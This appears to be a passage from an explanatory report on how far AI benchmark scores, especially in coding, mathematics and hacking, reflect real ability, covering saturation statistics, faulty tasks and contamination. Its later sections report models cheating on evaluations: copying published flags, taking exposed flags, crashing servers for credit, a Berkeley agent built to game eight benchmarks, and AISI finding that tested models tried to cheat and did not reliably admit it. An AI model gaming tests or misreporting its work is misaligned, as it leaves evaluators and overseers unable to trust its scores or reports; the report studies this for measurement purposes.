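The costs in the table are a third of those in the paper, because Kassianik and colleagues divide the cost of all three runs by the number of challenges solved in an average run. The models rank in the same order either way.

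The comparison between Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, depends heavily on the budget. When both are capped at $2.10, DeepSeek leads by ten points. When both are capped at 80 cents, its lead grows to about 20 points, because Opus 4.8 falls to 55.6%. When DeepSeek is capped at 80 cents and Opus 4.8 at $2.10, the two are level. A reader who isn't told the caps could draw a different conclusion from each comparison.

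The ranking by cost per success changes too, with DeepSeek cheaper than GPT-5.5 under the lower cap and more expensive under the higher one. Raising DeepSeek's cap produced about 12 more successful runs for an extra $18.45, or roughly $1.50 each, more than four times the average cost of successes under the lower cap. These figures also depend on the providers' prices. If a provider halved its price, its model could use twice as many tokens under the same cap, and its score could rise without any change in the model.

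On the defensive test, Opus 4.8 came first, and GPT-5.5 fell behind Luna. A larger budget helped less on this test. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The absolute scores are doubtful because the questions are old and public. Without access to the logs, Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%, so both may have seen some answers in training. Luna earned only 13% without the logs, which makes its lead over GPT-5.5 on the full test more convincing.

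Some of the lowest Cybench scores in the study were mainly due to refusals, not lack of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused 106 of its 117 runs. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the whole change to verification, because the runs took place at different times and Sol's defensive score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and scored zero. Its score accurately measures how much help these researchers got, but not what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

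## Does a score near the ceiling show that the task is mastered?

The first dispute is over what it means when the leading models all score near the top of a benchmark. OpenAI listed saturated benchmarks among GPT-6 Astra's achievements, which suggests that it treats a near-perfect score as evidence that the task is solved. Akhtar and colleagues accept that reading when the benchmark is valid, since the models may score alike because they can all do the task. But the models may also differ in ways that the test is too small or too easy to reveal. Faulty tasks may also stop scores from rising, so that a model stuck at 85% has solved nearly every task that can be solved.

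### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues express saturation as an index between 0 and 1. It depends on the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅, the number of tasks n and a setting α:

n_eff = n^α

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models' scores, measured in standard errors. If the scores are the same, R is 0 and the index is 1. As R grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.9 very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low and anything less very low. They count a benchmark as saturated if its index is at least 0.7.

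Suppose the best model scores 93% on 500 tasks and the fifth-best scores 88%. With the default α of 0.5, the 500 tasks count as about 22. The standard error of the gap is 8.7 points, R is 0.57 and the index is 0.72, which is high. With α set to 1, all 500 tasks count, so the standard error falls to 1.8 points, R rises to 2.7 and the index drops below 0.001, which is very low. The choice of α therefore determines whether the same two scores indicate a saturated benchmark or one that clearly separates its top models.

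The default setting matters most for very large benchmarks, because it multiplies the ordinary standard error by the fourth root of n, the number of tasks. A benchmark of 10,000 tasks can still count as saturated when the best model leads the fifth by almost six ordinary standard errors, while the limit for a benchmark of 40 tasks is 1.5 ordinary standard errors.

To test how much their settings affect the results, Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. Most of the others moved only to a neighbouring label. A higher α can only lower the index, so Akhtar and colleagues would have counted fewer saturated benchmarks with the ordinary formula. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than their estimate of the share of benchmarks that are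 saturated.

The index also doesn't separate saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. If the top five models score between 17% and 20% on 500 tasks, the index is 0.94, or very high, although even the best model fails four tasks in five. Anyone who uses the index to judge mastery also needs to look at the scores.

### Which benchmarks saturate

With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Akhtar and colleagues then compared the index with properties such as age, size, answer format and whether the test data were public. In a regression that included these properties together, a benchmark's age and number of tasks predicted the index most consistently.

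The evidence suggests that older benchmarks are more often saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Akhtar and colleagues think developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed test, but acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. Older benchmarks would also be more saturated if their creators had written them for weaker models.

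The result for size follows partly from how the index is calculated. With scores of 93% and 88%, the index is 0.72 on 500 tasks but 0.23 on 10,000, because more tasks give a smaller standard error. Larger benchmarks would therefore tend to have lower indices even if the gaps between their top models were no wider. A larger test can detect smaller differences, which is a real advantage, but the finding doesn't show that models take longer to master large benchmarks.

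Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from keeping test data hidden, and their slides list private test sets among the myths about what prevents saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the finding is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. If half of all benchmarks saturate whether or not their data are public, all four private ones would escape saturation by chance one time in 16, so even that result would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps.

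The comparison of answer formats is better supported. The sample had 28 benchmarks with closed formats such as multiple choice and 31 that required free answers. The two groups were similar in age, and their saturation did not differ meaningfully. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

Forty of the benchmarks had documented problems such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination. They were more saturated than the other 20, but also about 20 months older on average, so researchers had more time to solve them and to find their faults. In the slides, Akhtar and colleagues call saturation on a test with known validity problems the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude that a question about a model's ability is settled.

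### Comparing two models task by task

The index treats two models' scores as independent, as if each model had been tested on its own random selection of tasks, but both were tested on the same tasks. Tasks that both models pass, or both fail, provide no evidence about which is better. A selection that happens to be easy raises both scores, so it affects the difference between them less than it affects either score.

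Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models' results on each task, which statisticians call a paired comparison. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B )

When ρ is zero, this is the formula for independent scores. If both models have the same standard error and ρ is 0.5, the variance of the difference is halved, so its standard error is 29% smaller.

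The models that scored 93% and 88% on 500 tasks solved 465 and 440 of them. If only the first model solved 30 of the tasks and only the second solved another five, comparing the models task by task gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the difference, compared with 1.8 if the scores are treated as independent. The five-point lead grows from 2.7 standard errors to 4.3 without any new testing.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, checked how much this helps in practice, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference was about as large as that of a single model's score, as expected when ρ is 0.5.

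Testers can reduce the error further by running each model several times on every task and averaging the results. This reduces the noise from the model, which may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. Wang found that the noise from the model was usually larger in paired comparisons, which compare models task by task. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model scoring about 50% needs an 11-point lead for statistical significance if testers treat the scores as independent. A paired comparison reduces this to eight points, and adding repeated runs reduces it to between two and four.

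Some benchmarks that look saturated may therefore still distinguish between the top models. But a paired comparison requires each model's result on each task, and a launch table gives only the totals. Without the per-task results, Wang's finding lets readers of many benchmarks use the standard error of one score as a rough standard error for the difference.

Comparing models problem by problem helps less when they solve almost every problem. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra solved about 42 of 43 problems and Claude Fable 5.1 about 38. If Fable 5.1 also failed the problem that Astra failed, only four problems would separate the models, all in Astra's favour. If the models were equally good, each of those four would be like a coin toss, and all four would go to the same model one time in eight. Even the paired comparison would therefore not establish which model is better.

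Other corrections make the standard errors larger. Tasks that share material are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent tasks would. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points once he allowed for this. The same problem could affect CyberGym, whose 1,507 flaws come from 188 software projects. For a score of 83%, the standard error is 1.0 point if all the flaws are independent. It would be 2.7 points if every project had the same number of flaws and a model always solved either all or none of the flaws in a project.

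Comparing more models also produces more differences that are due to chance. Five models form ten pairs, and with ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one spurious difference would be 40%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Claims about their ranking held up only when the analysis both paired the models' results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

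Published error margins often leave out such corrections. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that the standard errors from typical test software are 40% to 60% too small. If they were 50% too small, the true standard error would be twice the reported one, which would more than cancel the usual gain from pairing.

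### Broken tasks in two coding benchmarks

Statistics cannot correct for a task whose grading rejects good work. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 tasks based on past bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a fix. Hidden tests, mostly written by the project's developers, check the fix. OpenAI had already paid software engineers to remove faulty tasks from an earlier version.

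By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To investigate, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

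In 49 of the tasks, the hidden tests required details that could not be inferred from what the model was given. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears in the original developer's fix but not in the bug report. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. One of these tasks came from a repair that fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

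The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass them and all the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% would then mean that the model had solved 97% of the solvable tasks. A reader who took 100% as the ceiling would conclude that the model still failed almost a fifth of ordinary repairs.

But models can still pass some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case because it had memorized details of the later software in training. Faulty tasks can thus lower the scores of models that solve the stated problem and raise the scores of models whose training data happened to reveal what the tests require. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

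The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only the tasks that o3 found difficult. As a model improves, faulty tasks make up a larger share of its failures. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible. If a model fails half of the sound tasks, about a tenth of its failures come from the impossible ones. If a better model fails only 5% of the sound tasks, that share rises to about half. Even a low fault rate can therefore substantially change how to interpret the last few points of a strong model's score.

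OpenAI's audit also could not show how many easier tasks had tests that were too lenient, because models pass those tasks. Overly lenient tests did turn up in SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the company's second audit. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged,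 so any faults there would add to the total.

The faults cannot simply have lowered the highest achievable score, because the top model must have passed some of the broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% corresponds to about 587 solved tasks. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks were not broken, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105.

Some of these successes were probably undeserved. OpenAI found tasks whose tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents judged this to be the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers in about 69 (9.4%). Both numbers are too small to account for all the broken tasks that the top model must have passed. In the remaining cases, the model must have met requirements that were missing from its instructions or contradicted by them, either by guessing well or by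 using prior knowledge of the project.

A score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro includes an unknown number of false successes, and some of the failures are also false, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct it. Rescoring every model on only the tasks that passed review would give a better estimate.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones the industry uses. Its criticism is more credible because it had released the first benchmark and recommended the second. It also gave examples from SWE-bench Verified that outsiders can check against the public code.

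### Errors in FrontierMath

Epoch AI found similar flaws in its own mathematics benchmark. It said in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. Human reviewers then checked the whole set, and the corrected version appeared a month later. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors.

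The 42% is 147 of the original 350 problems. Tier 4 was affected about as badly as the easier tiers, with 12 of its 50 problems corrected and another seven removed. Expert mathematicians had written and checked these problems, so careful preparation by experts did not guarantee a sound test.

A model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong. If a third of the answers in the key were wrong, even a perfect mathematician would score only about 67%. Had leading models levelled off near that score, people might have concluded that the models had reached the limit of their mathematical ability. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the errors barely changed the models' ranking. This is what one would expect if the errors affected every model about equally. The old benchmark therefore ranked the models more reliably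 than it measured how much mathematics they could do.

Astra's later score of 97.6% on Tier 4 is some evidence that the corrected answers are right. Models submit their answers as exact mathematical objects, such as large whole numbers or formulas, so they are very unlikely to match a wrong listed answer by accident. If Astra worked out its answers independently, at most one or two of the 43 listed answers can still be wrong. A high score can therefore help confirm a test's ceiling, whereas a plateau at 65% leaves it unclear whether the models are failing or the listed answers are wrong. This reasoning fails for any problem whose listed answer was in a model's training data.

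### CyberGym's ceiling

CyberGym's faults come from how its task descriptions were written. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) started from flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in open-source software. For each flaw, GPT-4.1 rephrased the programmer's note on the repair as a task description. It also discarded cases where the note was too vague or covered several repairs. When people checked 300 of the results, the filter was right in 96% of cases.

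An error rate of 4% would mean about 60 unsuitable tasks among the 1,507. Because the sample had only 300 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 6%. Epoch AI later estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague, which falls within that range, so two separate checks support a ceiling of roughly 95%.

Incomplete repairs could lower the ceiling further, because an input that triggers the intended flaw may also crash the repaired program and so count as a failure. Wang and colleagues found 17 incomplete repairs when they examined inputs that agents had produced during the tests. These are only about 1% of the benchmark, though, and some of the inputs may have been aimed at the wrong flaw.

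The security company depthfirst ran CyberGym itself and reports that some failures came from the test software or from how that software detects crashes. Its *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* concludes that the benchmark saturated before scores reached 100%. The company does not say how much these faults lower the highest achievable score. It sells security software and wants newer tests to replace CyberGym.

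At launch, the best models solved about 20% of the tasks, so it made little difference whether the ceiling was 85% or 95%. It matters a great deal for Mythos Preview's score of 83% in April 2026. If the ceiling is 95%, the model failed about one in eight of the solvable tasks, compared with about one in 40 if the ceiling is 85%. To find out which ceiling is closer to the truth, someone would have to read the roughly 250 failed attempts and sort them by cause.

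Developers usually report scores on Level 1, which gives the model a description of each flaw, so mastering it would not show that a model can find flaws for itself. The benchmark also has a Level 0, which provides only the code.

### Separating mastery from lost resolution

If five models can all reliably do school arithmetic, an arithmetic test can't rank them, but its scores are still accurate. Those scores don't show that the models are equally good at mathematics, so readers first need to know which task a developer claims the model has mastered.

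The best evidence for a narrow claim of mastery is the model's score on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. A model that has mastered the task should do about as well on those as on the original. The new test also needs to be large enough, because a model that solves all of 40 new tasks could still fail up to 7% of such tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it fails less than 1%, it would have to solve about 300 in a row. Whether 1% is low enough depends on what the model is used for.

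Reading the failures also helps. If nearly all of them come from vague instructions or errors in the answer key, the models have mastered the sound tasks, even at a score of 85%. If the failed tasks are sound and share a feature, such as long programs or an unusual type of software flaw, the models have a weakness that the average score doesn't show.

If models score alike on an old test but differ widely on a harder one, the old test was too easy to show the difference in their ability. For example, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on nearly saturated hacking tests but differed widely on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Similar scores on the harder tests would have supported the view that they were about equally capable.

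ExploitBench itself later became such a case. It consists of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code on web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and earns credit for up to 16 steps towards full control. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100%. According to *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, a commentary on the launch, OpenAI also tested Astra on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, and it scored 39.0%.

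That drop is far too large to be due to chance, and it is strong evidence that Astra had not mastered exploit development for flaws of this kind. But 39% may understate Astra's success rate on flaws that can be exploited. The original test used only flaws that its creators knew or strongly suspected would let an attacker run code in the browser. If the new set includes flaws that nobody can fully exploit, the highest possible score is below 100%. The newer flaws may also be harder, or Astra's training data may have included published exploits for the older ones.

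## Were the points earned by the skill the test names?

A correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the intended skill, remembered the answer from training, looked it up during the test or took advantage of a weakness in the task or its grader. For example, published exploits can distort scores on a test of exploit development, because a model that has read one may pass without developing anything.

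People who trust scores in aggregate assume that such shortcuts are rare or help all models about equally. Critics suspect that shortcuts account for much of the rise in scores. Safety evaluators worry instead that a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly.

### Fresh tasks of the same kind

Researchers can seldom check for contamination directly, because they have no access to commercial models' training data. Instead, they write new tasks that closely resemble the old ones and see whether a model's score drops. The comparison is fair only if both sets are equally hard.

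Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, ran this test on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The team, from the data company Scale AI, commissioned a new set of 1,205 problems called GSM1k. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Someone else solved the problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Because large numbers are harder for models, the team also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

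The two sets seem to be about equally hard. People who had to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K, also scored about the same on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. With about 1,200 problems in each set and scores around 80%, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 points. The drops were mainly in certain model families, such as Phi and Mistral. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about as well on the new problems as on the old. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not merely memorised answers.

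Memorization explained only part of the drop. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they saw in training, and the scores of models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's questions also tended to drop further (rank correlation 0.36). But one of the models with the largest drops gave the questions a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K problems in training and showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that scored best on the benchmark. A gap between old and new tasks can therefore show that a model is fitted to a test, but it doesn't establish that the model saw the answers.

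### Reused and live hacking contests

Hacking tasks are harder to match for difficulty, because the number of steps in a solution is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered models in five live hacking contests in July and August 2025, so neither the training data nor the web could contain the solutions. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two harnesses, with three attempts per task and a limit of about $3 per attempt. The average success rate was 6.3% in the live contests and 14.4% on 180 NYU CTF Bench tasks from 2017 to 2023.

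The percentages imply 176 live tasks. Even if all six combinations of model and harness had solved the same tasks, the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A difference in difficulty is more plausible, and Lee and colleagues checked for one using the weights that the website CTFtime gives to contests, based on participation, results and users' votes. The live contests averaged 39.6 and the reused ones 31.6, which suggests that the live tasks were somewhat harder.

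Two demanding contests account for most of that difference. The other three live contests have weights of 24.5 to 24.7, while the median for the reused ones is 24.8. A comparison limited to those three would be a fairer test of contamination. The weights also describe whole contests, not individual tasks, and Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive. The reused tasks gave inflated scores but the same ranking as the live ones, with GPT-4.1 first, Gemini second and Claude third.

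Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use any prior knowledge of the task. Successes on the reused tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because a fall of that size could be due to chance and an instruction cannot erase a solution from a model's memory. The instruction may also have reduced the models' use of legitimate knowledge.

### Looking up the answer

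A model with web access can find a published solution even if it never saw one in training. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one of their harnesses, its successes on NYU CTF Bench rose from 68 to 130 out of 540 (12.59% to 24.07%). In the logs, they found 63 cases where the model had copied the flag from a public source and eight where it had followed a published solution. The copied flags could account for the whole gain of 62, although some may come from repeated attempts at the same task. The model had instructions to begin with a web search, so the experiment is better evidence of how much lookup can raise a score than of how often models look up answers unprompted.

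Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They found that at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs contained a success due to cheating. CAISI counted three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company dreadnode found far more cheating. They gave 22 models web access and 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. An AI judge, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers checked the logs. Of the 210 successes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating. Counting those as failures lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

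The 37.1% is a share of successes, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs. The 78 cases make up 15% of all runs, still about 50 times CAISI's figure. Part of the difference arises because Kouremetis and colleagues gave every model a search tool and counted a search for a contest's published solutions as cheating, even without proof that the model had downloaded one. The instructions did not forbid such searches.

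Kouremetis and colleagues also ran the tests with an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately. Without it, Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 19 tasks, only eight of them without any sign of cheating. With it, the model passed 20, all cleanly. They ran each combination only once and estimate that two runs can differ by about four tasks by chance, but the number of clean passes rose by 12. Opus 4.8 had evidently looked up answers to many tasks that it could solve. Counting those answers as failures would have put its success rate at 35% instead of 87%.

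For the 21 models with usable results in both conditions, the same comparison gives a pass rate of about 42% without the instruction and a clean pass rate of 36% with it. By this measure, cheating inflated the average score by about six points rather than 15.

### From the first exploit to the flag

Even without the web, a model can get an unearned flag if the task's designer left it where the model can read it without breaking in. Milner, Shao and colleagues built CTF-Abacus, a program that reconstructs a run from its log, to find out where flags come from (*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, 2026). Their August 2026 results cover 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks.

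CTF-Abacus first puts the model's actions and the responses to them in order. It labels each action with a stage of an attack, such as gathering information, analysing a weakness or exploiting it. It then looks for the first action that exploits the target, the first appearance of the flag, and the submission. The last two can be read directly from the log, but an AI judge has to infer which action was the first real exploit.

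CTF-Abacus counts a run as a genuine solve if the model exploited the target and then received the flag from it. If the flag came from the target without an exploit, it is classed as exposed, and if it came from an outside source, it is classed as looked up. If the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning, a person read the log to decide whether the model had worked it out, remembered it or guessed. In one such run, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to analyse, but it called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag. An ordinary grader would have marked that run as a success.

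The models recovered 1,056 flags. They obtained 72.9% of these through verified exploits, with the share ranging from 62% to 87% across benchmarks. They obtained another 10.9% (115) by valid deduction, with no visible exploit. The remaining 16.2% (171) involved neither a verified exploit nor a valid deduction. Of these, 151 were exposed flags, and the models had remembered or looked up only 17.

The table gives the median result of the six models on each benchmark.

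| Benchmark | Attempts that recovered a flag | Recovered flags with a verified exploit |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

There were only five challenges in which all six models found the flag exposed. In 40% of the challenges that at least one model solved, some successes were backed by a verified exploit and others were not.

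Milner and colleagues then rescored the models, counting only flags with a verified exploit. Every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The models' ranking also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the old and new scores.

The change in order is weaker evidence than the general drop. The models' losses differ by only about five points, and each model's score, based on roughly 230 attempts, has a standard error of about three points. Milner and colleagues also found that the size of the correction varied less between models than expected by chance, but much more between benchmarks. Their results are good evidence that some benchmarks give away more flags than others, but not that some models are more likely to take them.

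### Limits of the reconstruction

The verdicts depend on two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 4.8 was also one of the models under test. The judges largely agreed with each other. Security researchers re-examined 92 runs without seeing the verdicts and agreed with 93.5% of the genuine-solve verdicts and 86.7% of the exposed-flag verdicts. If the judges were wrong in every disagreement and erred at the same rates across the full data, the verified share would fall only from 72.9% to about 70%. But the sample is small, and the 86.7% figure probably comes from just 15 to 30 runs.

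Counting only visible exploits is too strict for some tasks. In one reverse-engineering challenge, all six models deduced the flag by valid reasoning without attacking anything. Crediting all 115 such deductions raises the share of supported flags to 83.8% and reduces the average loss from about 21 points to 12. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on very easy tasks even a human reviewer cannot always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

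The spending limit may have made exploits look rarer than they are. Milner and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure once it had cost $3, and a long exploit is more likely to reach that limit than a quick look at an exposed file.

The Cybench result is the most doubtful. The median model recovered only 36% of the flags, whereas several models tested by Kassianik and colleagues solved more than 75% of the tasks under a lower spending cap. In at least one Cybench run, Opus 4.8 could not reach the target over the network, so it could not solve the task honestly and took the flag from a published solution. Faults like this would make shortcuts look more common than they are in a working test.

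### Graders that award unearned points

In these cases the flag was at least correct, but a weak grader can also award points when the model has not done the task. Hamin and Edelman found that in at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs for its internal version of CVE-Bench, the model earned its point by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent could score highly on benchmarks without solving a single task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent exploited weaknesses in eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It earned perfect or near-perfect scores on seven of them and 73% on the other.

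The team designed its agent to cheat, so the result is not evidence that any developer's model earned its published score by cheating. But it means that a near-perfect score is poor evidence of ability unless someone has checked how the model earned it.

Models also try to cheat without anyone designing them to. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its hacking evaluations had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%.

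### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can even prevent testers from producing a usable score. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

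| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester excludes the five runs with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

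None of these rules is clearly right. METR's usual rule implies that the model could not have solved the five tasks honestly, but Opus 4.8 solved many Cybench tasks honestly after first cheating on them. Leaving the runs out implies that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but it may cheat most often where an honest solution is hardest. For Sol, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

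METR does not consider any of the three values robust. The lowest puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Those scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

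The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

### How much of the recent gains these effects explain

Shortcuts can explain a rise in scores only if newer models benefit from them more than older ones did. A flag that was already exposed in an InterCode-CTF task in 2023 could have raised GPT-4's score as well as later models' scores. Newer models may be better at finding such flags, but the evidence on this is mixed. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more on "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Kouremetis and colleagues found no such relationship among the 22 models they studied and report that AISI found no clear trend either.

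Looking up answers cannot explain most of the rise on Cybench, even on pessimistic assumptions. In August 2024, the best model solved seven of the 40 tasks with one attempt at each. In 2026, Kouremetis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on 23 of the tasks, and it solved 20 without any sign of cheating. Even if it had failed the other 17, it would have scored 50%, almost three times the 2024 record.

That estimate does not rule out memorization, because the audit counted a run as clean even if the model had learned the solution in training. CTF-Abacus has the same weakness. It identified nine flags that a model had recited from memory, but it still credits a model with a genuine solve if the model remembers the method and carries it out against the target.

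New tasks are a better check of skill, and models do much worse on them. In the CTFusion study, models from 2024 and 2025 succeeded less than half as often on live tasks as on reused ones. GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench score also fell by more than half on the version rebuilt from recent flaws. Part of both drops may come from the new tasks being harder, so the drops do not measure the effect of memory alone.

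On the AI Security Institute's expert hacking tasks, which are harder to memorise, the best success rate rose from zero to 73% in about a year. Even if 14% of all attempts, roughly GPT-5.4's cheating rate, had succeeded only through cheating, the success rate without them would still be 59%. So neither memorisation nor cheating is likely to explain most of the rise.

Small differences between rival models are much easier to explain away. In the CTF-Abacus study, counting only verified exploits lowered some models' scores by five points more than others', either by chance or because the models behaved differently. A lead of two or three points on a public hacking benchmark could therefore disappear once someone checked how each model found its flags.

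## Do isolated hacking tasks predict success against real systems?

The third dispute is over how well success at isolated hacking tasks predicts success in a whole attack. People who trust scores in aggregate expect the two to rise together. Critics expect a wide gap because a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge covers only a small part of an attack. A model that earned every flag with a genuine exploit might still be unable to break into a company's network. Safety evaluators need an answer because they use test results to judge what a model could do outside the laboratory.

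### What a CTF leaves out

Unlike a CTF player, an attacker first has to find a target. Most machines on a company's network have no useful weakness, so much of the work is deciding which ones to try.

Attackers may not need a software flaw to get in. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cited in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of these, attacks on public-facing applications and on remote services, resemble capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. The other two, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, depend on deceiving people or obtaining their passwords.

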